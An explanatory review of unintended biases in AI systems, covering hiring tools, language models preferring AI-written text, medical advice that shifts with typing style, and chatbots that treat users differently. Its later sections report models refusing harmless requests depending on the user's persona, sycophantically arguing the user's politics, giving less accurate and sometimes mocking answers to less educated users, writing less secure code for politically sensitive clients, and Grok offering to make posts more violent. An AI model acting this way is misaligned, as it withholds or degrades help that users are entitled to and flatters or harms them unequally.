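# Unintended and emergent biases in deployed AI systems, beyond the protected categories

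## What is an emergent bias, and what do ordinary audits check?

AI systems that rank job applicants, mark essays or answer questions can treat some people or subjects better than others. Most research and nearly all regulation on such bias concerns race, sex and a few similar characteristics. But systems also respond to traits that appear in no discrimination statute and that no designer meant them to use. In 2021, reporters at the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested a tool from the Munich start-up Retorio that rates an applicant's personality from a short video. The scores changed when there was a bookshelf in the background, even though the applicant gave the same answers, and Retorio presumably did not intend this.

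A bias here means a systematic shift in a system's output caused by a feature of the input. A tool that gives the same video a different score each time is unreliable, but it is biased only if some feature pushes the scores in a consistent direction. Whether the shift is unfair is a separate question, though much of the literature treats the two as one. *Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996), still the usual starting point, kept the word for systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups". *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) sets out that definition at length. If unfairness is part of the definition, nobody can measure a bias without first settling an ethical argument. For example, a CV screener might mark applicants down for spelling mistakes by the same amount whatever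 the job, and most people would accept that penalty for a proofreader but object to it for a forklift driver.

Discrimination law forbids unequal treatment based on certain characteristics, such as race, sex and religion, which are called protected categories. Any other characteristic is an unprotected trait, such as someone's writing style, a hobby, the type of school they attended, or the furniture behind them on a video call. Disadvantaging someone based on an unprotected trait may still be wrong, and sometimes unlawful, but showing that requires a further argument.

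### Where a bias comes from

Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from people and institutions and exists before the system does. Their example is a loan-advice program that marks applicants down for living in a poor neighbourhood because the lender already distrusted such applicants. Technical bias comes from technical limits or from reducing something human to numbers. For example, a transplant database that displays possible recipients one screenful at a time favours the patients on the first screen, even if nobody intends it to. Emergent bias appears only once people use the system, either because society has changed since the design or because the real users differ from the ones the designers imagined. A real case is the programme that matches new American doctors to hospitals. Its algorithm dated from a time when few applicants had a spouse who was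 also applying, and it served couples badly as more women entered medicine.

Later writers extended these categories to machine learning. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) treats the use of arrest records to measure crime as technical bias, because an arrest is a record of what the police did. It describes emergent bias as a feedback process in which a system's decisions change the world that supplies its next data. If a program sends patrols to the districts with the most recorded arrests, the patrols record more arrests there, whatever the true crime rate. Dobbe and colleagues criticized researchers for considering only the prejudices already present in training data, and Simon and colleagues repeated the criticism two years later.

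In all these versions an emergent bias begins after release. The present use of the term is wider and covers any bias that arises from training or use without anyone specifying it, including a preference that forms while developers are still building the system. The meaning widened because a trained model, unlike the software of 1996, has no programmer-written rules that somebody can read, and its developers may learn of a preference only when an outsider happens to find it.

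The wider term includes the older ones, and it is useful when a bias is first discovered, because the cause is usually still unknown. At that point, observers can establish only that the shift exists and that no one asked for it. Once somebody has traced the bias to its cause, Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories are the better tool. For example, the people who rated Retorio's training videos may have thought better of applicants with books, in which case Friedman and Nissenbaum would have classed the bookshelf effect as preexisting bias.

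### How a language model gets its preferences

Many of these systems are language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable next time. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, typically requests followed by good answers.

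Many developers then add a reward model, a second model whose job is to score answers. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and from many thousands of such choices the reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer people choose. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

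Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73%. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Nobody writes an instruction such as "prefer applicants who write formally" at any stage of training. Yet the finished model can judge a CV against a job description, and its parameters must determine how it decides close cases. It may favour formal writing because the pretraining text associates formal prose with competence, or because the people who compared answers during training preferred it. An employer who buys the model has no record of either influence, and has to test the model to find out whether it has this preference.

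### How a standard audit works

Most testing starts from the categories protected by law. The auditor sorts the people a system has judged into those categories and compares how often each group gets the good outcome. For a hiring tool, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. Dividing a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate gives its impact ratio.

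Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or about 0.67. The usual benchmark is the four-fifths rule, which comes from joint guidelines by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, and other agencies. These agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 1978). To reach 0.8, the tool would have had to pass 48 women instead of 40.

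The guidelines treat the threshold as a rule of thumb. If only ten men and ten women had applied and the tool had passed three men and two women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the gap would be one person, too small to be evidence of bias. With 200 people in each group, a gap this large or larger in pass rates would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. A ratio above 0.8 can still count against an employer if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. An employer with a lower ratio may keep the procedure by showing that it is a valid predictor of job performance.

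The ratio also depends on how high the rates are, not just on the gap between them. A gap of ten percentage points gives a ratio of 0.67 when the rates are 30% and 20%, but 0.89 when they are 90% and 80%. If the auditor in the example had compared rejection rates, 70% and 80%, the two figures would have looked close. Readers therefore need the underlying rates to interpret an impact ratio.

New York City requires this calculation. Under Local Law 144, as summarized in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may use an automated employment decision tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. The audit categories, as listed by the law firm Venable (2023), are the two sexes and seven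 racial or ethnic groups: white, Black, Asian, Hispanic, Native American (including Alaska Natives), Pacific Islander (including Native Hawaiians), and people of more than one race. The auditor must also compute ratios for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women or white men. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so the smallest groups can go unexamined.

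That list is shorter than the list of protected categories. Federal law forbids discrimination by age, disability and religion, but a Local Law 144 audit covers none of them, and the four-fifths guidelines expressly leave age and disability to other statutes. The city also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with the audit requirement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published a comment on the draft rule objecting that the method "equates bias with score or categorization differences by group" and ignores whether the scores are valid. The objection is sound to the extent that an auditor needs other evidence to explain why selection rates differ between groups.

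### The state of the rules

Local Law 144 remains in force, but enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing the city's handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a study of how such tools affect employees.

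The federal government is withdrawing from this approach. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. It reasoned that holding employers liable for unequal outcomes, whatever their intent, pushes them to take race into account. A Justice Department press release explains that, under the opinion, an employer can defend a test with unequal results by showing that it is reasonable or useful, and a challenger must then identify an alternative that works equally well with less unequal results. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 on rescinding its interpretive parts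 of the guidelines, with the rescission taking effect in January 2027.

New York City's audit rule takes its categories from the EEO-1 report, the annual form on which large employers tell the EEOC the race and sex of their workers. The EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the form in July and voted 2–1 to do so on December 8, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). This does not repeal the city's law, but the city may have to write out the categories itself. State law is moving in the opposite direction. New York has amended its human rights law to expressly forbid neutral employment practices that have a discriminatory impact on a protected group, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 1, 2026, according to Cunningham and Witt's (2026) survey of state and local rules.

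The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates data as well as outcomes. For high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, Article 10 requires developers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Developers must also take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases, and the data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. To check for bias, they may in exceptional cases process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, under strict safeguards. The article doesn't prescribe a ratio or a list of groups, so developers can look beyond the usual categories, but one who checks only sex and ethnicity can plausibly claim to have complied. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In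 November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring tools.

### Benchmarks for language models

A language model that answers open questions produces no selection rates, so researchers test it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. One widely used bias benchmark is BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA), which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. It contains about 58,000 questions on nine characteristics: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status and sexual orientation. It also has questions that combine race with gender or socio-economic status.

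Each item comes in an ambiguous and an informative version. In one item, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a ride on a phone, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using it. The ambiguous version gives no clue, so the correct answer is that one cannot tell, and a model that names the grandfather has relied on a stereotype. The informative version states who struggled, and tests whether the model follows the text even when it contradicts the stereotype. The models that Parrish and colleagues tested were on average up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer agreed with a stereotype than when it conflicted with one.

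BBQ covers more than Local Law 144 does, including physical appearance and socio-economic status, which US federal employment law does not protect as such. But each of its questions tests a stereotype that the question writers already knew about. BBQ has no question about bookshelves, for example, and a model with a perfect score could still have any preference that nobody thought to test.

### How a system can pass and still reject people for an untested trait

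A hypothetical screening tool passes 40% of applicants who write a formal cover letter and 10% of those who write an informal one. Of 1,000 applicants, half use each style. Women use the formal style slightly more often (260 of 500) than men (240 of 500). A real audit would use the same arithmetic.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 128 | 25.6% | 1.00 |
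| Men | 500 | 122 | 24.4% | 0.95 |
| Formal letter | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Informal letter | 500 | 50 | 10% | 0.25 |

An audit by sex yields a ratio of 0.95, well above four-fifths. The ratio for informal writers is 0.25, far worse than for the women in the earlier example, but an auditor would have the last two rows only after sorting applicants by the style of their letters. The result for sex is correct but has almost no bearing on style, because men and women write in nearly the same mix of styles.

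If the mix of writing styles differs enough between men and women, style becomes a proxy for sex, meaning that it stands in for sex because the two are correlated. If 60% of the women and 40% of the men write formally, the selection rates become 28% and 22%, the ratio falls to 0.79, and the tool misses the threshold. An auditor would then report a gap between the sexes without learning that the style of the cover letters produced it. An ordinary audit can therefore catch a bias on an unprotected trait only when the trait happens to correlate with a category the audit checks, and it reports the bias as a gap in that category.

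Even an auditor who added the missing rows would have trouble telling whether the tool was responding to informal writing or to inexperience, since informal writers might also be less experienced. The usual remedy is a counterfactual pair, two inputs that are identical except for the one trait under test. The auditor takes a single application, writes the cover letter in both styles with the same facts, and submits both versions. Experience then cannot explain a difference in the verdict.

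Auditors use many pairs because one pair proves little, particularly with language models, which can give different answers to the same input. Suppose they submit 100 applications, each in a formal and an informal version, and the tool accepts 62 of the formal versions and 50 of the informal ones. The effect size is 12 percentage points. To test whether chance explains the difference, auditors compare only the pairs with different verdicts, since the rest don't show which style the tool favours. If the tool accepted only the formal version in 15 pairs and only the informal version in 3, chance is a poor explanation, because 18 tosses of a fair coin come out at least that lopsided less than 1% of the time.

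The method assumes that the two versions are identical except for one trait, which is hard to guarantee. A letter rewritten to be more formal may also become longer, or suggest a different age or social class, and the auditor then measures the combined effect of several traits but attributes it to one. Length is easy to hold constant, but impressions of class are much harder to control because, for many readers, they are part of formality. The auditor must also name the trait before writing the first pair, just as somebody had to think of putting a bookshelf in the picture. For this reason, some researchers now use language models to propose candidate traits automatically.

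## Which traits outside the usual lists change decisions about people?

A trait that changes a decision may be irrelevant, a proxy for a protected category, or useful evidence about the person. A counterfactual pair measures the size of the change but can't show which of these applies, because that depends partly on what the decision is for.

### Glasses, headscarves and bookshelves

Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes a test of Retorio's software in which reporters made several hundred video clips, changing one factor at a time. In some, an actress answered the interview questions with the same words and manner in different outfits. For the rest, video producers digitally altered recordings of a varied group of people. The effect on personality scores varied by trait, and some of the differences were considerable.

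According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, job-screening software scored an actress as less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. It scored an Asian applicant as much more conscientious in front of a bookshelf or pictures than in front of a plain background. Darkening a video of a Black woman lowered her score for agreeableness and raised her score for neuroticism. Changes to the sound had little effect, although the software's maker said it analysed voice and speech as well as gestures and facial expressions.

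Retorio replied that such factors count "just like in a normal job interview". In this test, the journalists supplied the bookshelf, so it revealed nothing about the applicant. Applicants who arrange their own background carefully may also prepare carefully for other things, but anyone who hears of the effect can put up the same picture. As a measure of personality, the background is close to arbitrary. Many women who wear a headscarf do so for religious reasons, so a score that changes with the headscarf is likely to change with religion, even if the change here was flattering. The test can't show whether the effect of a dark picture comes from skin colour or a cheap camera.

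### Text written by AI

Many applicants and sellers now write with the help of a language model, and a language model may also be the first to read what they send. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favour text written by language models. They took human-written descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write rival descriptions. The same five models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend. Human raters, who did not know which text was which, did the same task with the descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

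| Item | Writer of the AI text | Humans choosing the AI text | Models choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The control over content was good for products, because the models wrote from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human text. For papers, the models received everything but the abstract and had to keep to a similar length. The control was weakest for films, because the models received only the title and year and may have mentioned different parts of the plot.

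Each pair appeared in both orders because language models often favour whichever option comes first. Swapping the order keeps this bias from favouring either text, but the bias still hides part of the model's preference. Suppose a model takes the first option 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. It would then pick the AI text only 58% of the time overall (half of 80, plus 90% of 20). The figures for some models are therefore probably too low.

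Laurito and colleagues used the human choices as an upper limit on how much better writing could explain the preference for AI text. By that standard, writing quality explains a fair part of the preference on abstracts and almost none of it on products. The human panel was small, with 13 research assistants in total and six for each type of item, so a larger panel could easily change the smaller gaps. The 53-point gap on products is much harder to attribute to six unusual people. Even if the AI text was better written, both texts described the same product, so the better description was not evidence of a better product. In a real market, a careful advertisement might once have been evidence of a careful seller, but it is weaker evidence when anyone can produce one in seconds.

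The preference for AI prose could also work as a proxy for class, race or nationality. Laurito and colleagues point out that human prose sometimes carries signs of these traits, which AI prose mostly lacks. They add that they can't tell from their data whether the models were reacting to those signs or to AI style itself. They also expect people who cannot or will not pay for good AI writing help to lose most.

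### CVs written by the model that screens them

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether language models favour their own writing when they compare CVs. The study used 2,245 real CVs from 24 occupations, all written before AI writing tools were common. Nine models each read a CV without its opening summary and wrote a new one, leaving the jobs, skills and education unchanged. Each model then compared its own summary with the person's original and picked the stronger one.

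Before any adjustment, eight of the nine models showed a large preference for their own text. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for measurable differences in the writing, such as length, vocabulary, tone and overlap with the rest of the CV, the five larger models were still 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summary than the human one. A gap of 82 points means the model chose its own summary about 91 times in 100. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, showed gaps of 28 and 12 points.

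Part of this preference may still reflect differences in quality. A quarter of the human-written summaries had 32 words or fewer, and the shortest had three, while the models could use the whole CV and were told to write a summary of typical length. Statistical adjustment corrects only roughly for such uneven pairs. In a second version of the experiment, the models only polished the existing summaries, and the preference shrank but remained strong in most models. Xu and colleagues also paid 18 people to judge some of the pairs, and the three models in that comparison kept choosing their own summaries even when the human judges thought the human-written one was better.

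It is less clear whether this is *self*-preference, because the main comparison is between a model's own text and a human's, and a general preference for AI prose would produce the same result. When Xu and colleagues had three of the models choose between their own summaries and another model's, the results were weaker and mixed. After adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text by 15.5 points over LLaMA's and 12 points over GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. None of these preferences was statistically significant when measured against the human judges' choices.

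Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used Laurito's data to test whether models favour their own text over other models' text. The same five models wrote the text and chose between items, so their choices of their own text could be compared with their choices of each other's. For products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of item, the premium for a model's own text was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), after adjusting for how popular each writer was overall and how much each chooser favoured AI text in general. To check whether chance could produce this result, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of matching choosers to writers, and 17 gave a premium at least as large. The design had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point premium, so a large effect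 is unlikely, but the test could have missed one of two or three points.

Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer affects its business. But the calculation uses public data, and other work suggests the same conclusion. Żatuchin cites, for example, Yang and colleagues (2026), who tested 20 models on pairs of texts of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down. A shared taste means that applicants don't need to guess which model the employer uses, since nearly any model will help them. Applicants who write without one are at a disadvantage.

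To estimate how much that might matter, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting. In each run, a model picked four finalists from ten CVs, with a human and an AI version for each of five candidates. Depending on the occupation, the AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting and the smallest in agriculture and car repair. The effect in real hiring is probably smaller, because a real screener also has the candidate's work history, which varies far more than the prose. In the paired comparisons behind the main results, the models were given only the summaries, without a job description.

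In these experiments the two versions of the CV described the same candidate, so the preference for the polished one can't have picked out better workers. An employer could still argue that polish shows diligence, or skill with tools the job requires, which is plausible for some office jobs. There is also little evidence that language models pick out better workers when screening CVs in general. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, note that few studies have tested whether the models' decisions are valid, partly because researchers lack large sets of CVs that have a known correct ranking and were not in the models' training data.

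### The style of a patient's message

Medical advice is a harder case, because the way a patient writes can carry medical information. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on 61 synthetic cancer cases, each with a message from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. The models were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. According to MIT News, the idea came by accident when Gourabathina was swapping gender cues in patients' notes and noticed that stray white space also changed the answers.

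The team altered each message in nine ways that left the medical facts alone, then checked whether the advice changed on whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician or needed further clinical resources. To allow for random variation, they subtracted the changes that occurred when they simply re-ran the original. For managing at home, five of the alterations had these average effects, in percentage points:

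| Alteration | Answers that changed | Answers that changed to "manage at home" |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 |

If both columns are shares of all cases, as the paper's definitions suggest, the difference between them is the share that moved toward more care. On that reading, most of the changes after typos went toward more care. Colourful wording had the largest effect, but it moved about as many answers one way as the other, as plain unreliability would. Nearly all the answers that changed after the text was put in lower case moved toward staying at home, which is a bias in the strict sense. Gourabathina and colleagues are more cautious, describing the models as brittle without claiming that any one alteration reliably pushes the advice in a given direction.

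The evidence that the alterations shift answers towards less care is stronger for the question about seeing a clinician. Averaged over the nine alterations, the share of answers that dropped the visit rose by 3.8 points, while the share that changed in either direction rose by only 2.8, so changes in favour of a visit must have become rarer. The alterations also raised the rate of wrongly advising patients to manage at home by about 4 points, judged against clinicians' answers, which were available for most of the cases.

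Simple text-editing rules added the typos and spaces, so nothing else in the messages changed. A small language model rewrote the messages for the uncertain and colourful versions, and it may have blurred some symptoms. In a separate test of diagnosis on about 1,300 cases, typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, but capital letters and a swapped gender lowered it by roughly as much. Most of the cases came from a public set of medical exam questions, so the models may have seen many of them in training and done worse on any version that differed from the original. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and all these effects may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

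Writing style can reasonably affect a medical decision. A doctor may discount a dramatic description from a patient who always writes that way, and suddenly garbled writing can be a symptom of a stroke, which calls for more care. Neither reason applies to a double space. Clinicians also seem to rely on style less than the models do. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) tested both on altered cases and found that gender and language style changed the models' treatment recommendations more than the clinicians'. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) notes that language models handle slang and typos better than earlier software did, so poor comprehension is not an obvious explanation for the difference.

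Extra spaces in a patient's message have no medical meaning, but some groups of patients may be more likely to type them. Gourabathina and colleagues used typos and extra spaces to imitate messages from people with limited English or little experience of computers, and limited English is often linked to national origin, a protected category. Earlier research had associated uncertain and colourful language with female authors. When messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

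### Prestige, career gaps and home address

The name of a university or an employer also affects the models' judgements. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence, including two studies. Iso and colleagues (2025) found that models still preferred prestigious education in hiring tests, even where training had reduced demographic bias. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) gave 3,000 short cases to 11 models and found that prestige and authority mattered as much as demographic traits.

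Prestige is the easiest of these traits to defend as evidence of ability. A selective university has already compared its students with many others, so an employer who knows little else about a candidate can reasonably use the result. Prestige is less useful when better evidence is available. A reviewer can judge a scientific paper directly, and an employer can learn more from ten years of work history than from a degree. A model may also use prestige to guess at a record it has not seen. *Prestige over merit* (2025), which simulated scientific peer review, found that a language model asked to generate CVs gave researchers at low-prestige institutions fewer publications and citations. Admission to prestigious universities also depends partly on family background, so prestige can be a proxy for class and, in many countries, for race.

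The evidence on career gaps concerns models' stated opinions rather than their hiring decisions. *BiasLab* (2026) presented ten models with the statement that candidates with an employment gap perform as well on the job as others, and with the opposite statement. All ten leaned toward equal performance, but a model can endorse that view and still rank a CV with a gap lower. A direct test would use pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap, much as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested for racial bias with 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates.

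An employer might penalize an employment gap because skills fade. But according to *BiasLab*, research on gaps mostly examines hiring stigma and lower pay, and little of it examines how people perform after they return to work. One study it cites, by Stewart, found wage penalties of up to 31% for mothers returning to work. If mothers take more of these breaks than fathers do, penalizing gaps disadvantages women more than men.

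Home address is probably the most familiar proxy. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) uses it as one, pairing mortgage applications that are identical except for the neighbourhood, which is mostly minority in one and mostly white in the other. The neighbourhoods are otherwise matched, and the paper compares how often four language models refuse each application and the reasons they give. Real lenders had turned down all the applications, so the comparison covers only weak or borderline files. A lender has a legitimate interest in location because the house secures the loan, but it can get the house's value from an appraisal without relying on a language model's associations with the neighbourhood.

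## Do chatbots treat some users and causes worse without being told to?

Unlike a hiring tool, a general chatbot usually makes no formal decision about its users, but it can refuse their requests, answer less accurately or write worse code. If it does this more often for some people or subjects, the users affected are unlikely to notice, because they don't see the answers other people would have received.

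### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Chatbots decline some requests, such as those for bomb designs, because of training and filters called guardrails. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) tested whether the guardrails of GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, varied with the user's identity. Each conversation opened with a short invented biography of the user, followed by a sensitive request. For example, Sarah, a Minnesota Vikings fan from the Midwest, might ask how people cheat on tests. The team sent more than 225,000 requests and used another model, GPT-4o, to label the refusals, including replies that politely changed the subject.

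The clearest differences were political. These are the shares of requests that GPT-3.5 refused:

| The user asks for | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| A conservative position | 44% | 76% |
| A liberal position | 68% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 was more willing to argue for a view the user held. Li and colleagues treat this as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to side with the user. This behavior puts anyone who wants to read the other side's case at a disadvantage. The percentages don't show how often GPT-3.5 refused ordinary requests, because the team kept only requests that the model refused for some test users but not others.

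GPT-3.5's refusals suggest that the football team a user supports worked as a weak proxy for politics, even though the fans' biographies did not mention politics. The researchers correlated each fan's pattern of refusals with the average pattern for conservative users and with the average for liberal users, then subtracted the second correlation from the first to score how much the guardrails treated that fan like a conservative. Across the teams of the National Football League, this score had a correlation of 0.42 with the fans' actual politics, measured as the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Chance would produce a correlation that strong about 2% of the time, but it explains less than a fifth of the variation between teams (0.42 squared is 0.18). Fans of the Los Angeles Chargers had consistently higher refusal rates for every type of request, which a guess about their politics would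 not explain.

ChatGPT wrote the biographies in sets of five for each group, and they differed in more than the trait being tested. The Asian-American users always named the country their family had come from, while Black and white users did not always do so. Li and colleagues also compared two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group. The choice of set hardly affected how often GPT-3.5 refused political requests, but it did affect how often it refused requests for dangerous or illegal information. This weakens their findings that GPT-3.5 refused such requests more often from women and from Asian Americans, because each group had only one set of five biographies. The political results are more reliable, at least for this model.

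Later models differ a great deal in how often they decline harmless tasks. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that these false refusals depended most on the model, then on the task, but that the persona named in the prompt also had an effect. In the study's statistical model, a Black persona multiplied the odds of refusal by about 14 and a white persona by about 9, both relative to the same reference persona, while "man" made almost no difference. Because both racial personas raised the odds so much, most of the effect seems to come from mentioning race at all.

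Newer chatbots still guess a user's views from a profile. A test recorded in the AI Incident Database used two invented users, one with more conspiratorial beliefs than the other, and neither profile mentioned the climate. ChatGPT suggested that the more conspiratorial user look into known climate disinformers, though it warned about their reliability. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, recommended following such people and offered to make posts against the UN climate talks more "violent". Two profiles are too few to estimate how often this happens.

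### Less accurate answers for less educated users

Users can see a refusal, but they may not notice a wrong answer. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the much smaller Llama 3-8B on multiple-choice questions preceded by a short description of the user. Of these questions, 817 tested common misconceptions and 1,000 came from science exams. The descriptions varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. For comparison, each model also answered the questions with no description.

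On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. The effects were smaller on the science questions, which were easier for the models. Claude still did significantly worse on these for less educated users, but GPT-4's decline was small enough to be chance. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Country made little difference for highly educated users, except that Claude did worse for those from Iran.

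Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, against 3.6% when it had no description of the user. The other two models showed no such increase. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, and in less than 1% of its refusals to highly educated users. Claude declined to answer questions about topics such as nuclear power, anatomy and the September 11 attacks for less educated users from Iran or Russia, although it answered the same questions correctly for other users.

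Some of the mockery imitated broken English or a rural American accent, which suggests another explanation for part of the result. Text that opens with a character sketch often continues in that character's voice, so a model trained to continue text may sometimes have given the answer that the person in the sketch would probably give. That would still be a failure, since the user asked for the right answer, but it might be rarer in normal use, where people don't open with a caricature of themselves. Poole-Dayan and colleagues accept that their descriptions, many of them written by a language model, may exaggerate the effect.

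The setup was unusual in 2024, but it has become more realistic as chatbots store details about their users and draw on them in later conversations. Gourabathina and colleagues found a related effect in tests of medical advice when they changed only the style of the message and included no biography. The accuracy figures apply to models from early 2024, and current models could do better or worse.

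### Insecure code for politically sensitive clients

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested whether the quality of AI-written code depends on whom the code is for. It tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the opening instruction, which named different clients or settings, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, and a second language model rated the security of each program from 1 to 5.

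When the instruction named no client, 19% of the programs were vulnerable to attack, compared with 27.2% when the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The difference is about 8 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as an increase of almost 50%. Each wording produced 250 programs. If the baseline also comes from 250, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. That would be fair evidence if this wording had been picked in advance, but there were about 120 wordings to compare, so three or four would show such a gap even if none had any effect. This gap appears to be the largest CrowdStrike found.

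The comparison also changes both the type of system and the client's location, and industrial control code may be harder to secure wherever the client is. A fairer baseline would be the same system in another place. CrowdStrike does report that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code. This is probably better evidence because it should draw on many wordings, but CrowdStrike gives no rates for it and doesn't say how the same words affected code from the two Western models it tested.

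A person at CrowdStrike rated 85 of the programs by hand, and the judge model identified the vulnerable ones with 91% accuracy. Random errors by the judge would tend to hide a difference between clients, and its errors could create one only if political names in the code affected its ratings.

CrowdStrike's findings on refusals are harder to dismiss. DeepSeek-R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program, but its answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model without DeepSeek's app, so a filter outside the model can't have caused the refusals.

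CrowdStrike sells security products and gains from concern about AI coding tools, but it published its method in enough detail for others to repeat the test. It acknowledges that its explanation for the insecure code is conjecture. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have given it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. Training can affect a model's behavior outside the intended setting, but CrowdStrike had no access to DeepSeek's training and could not check whether that happened here.

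### Preferences over countries and people

Other researchers start from models' stated preferences rather than from a difference in treatment. In the best-known attempt, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to reply "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question several times, with the options in both orders.

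They then looked for a set of scores, called utilities, that would account for the answers. Their formula treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with its own mean and variance. The probability that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is

Φ((mean of x − mean of y) / √(variance of x + variance of y)),

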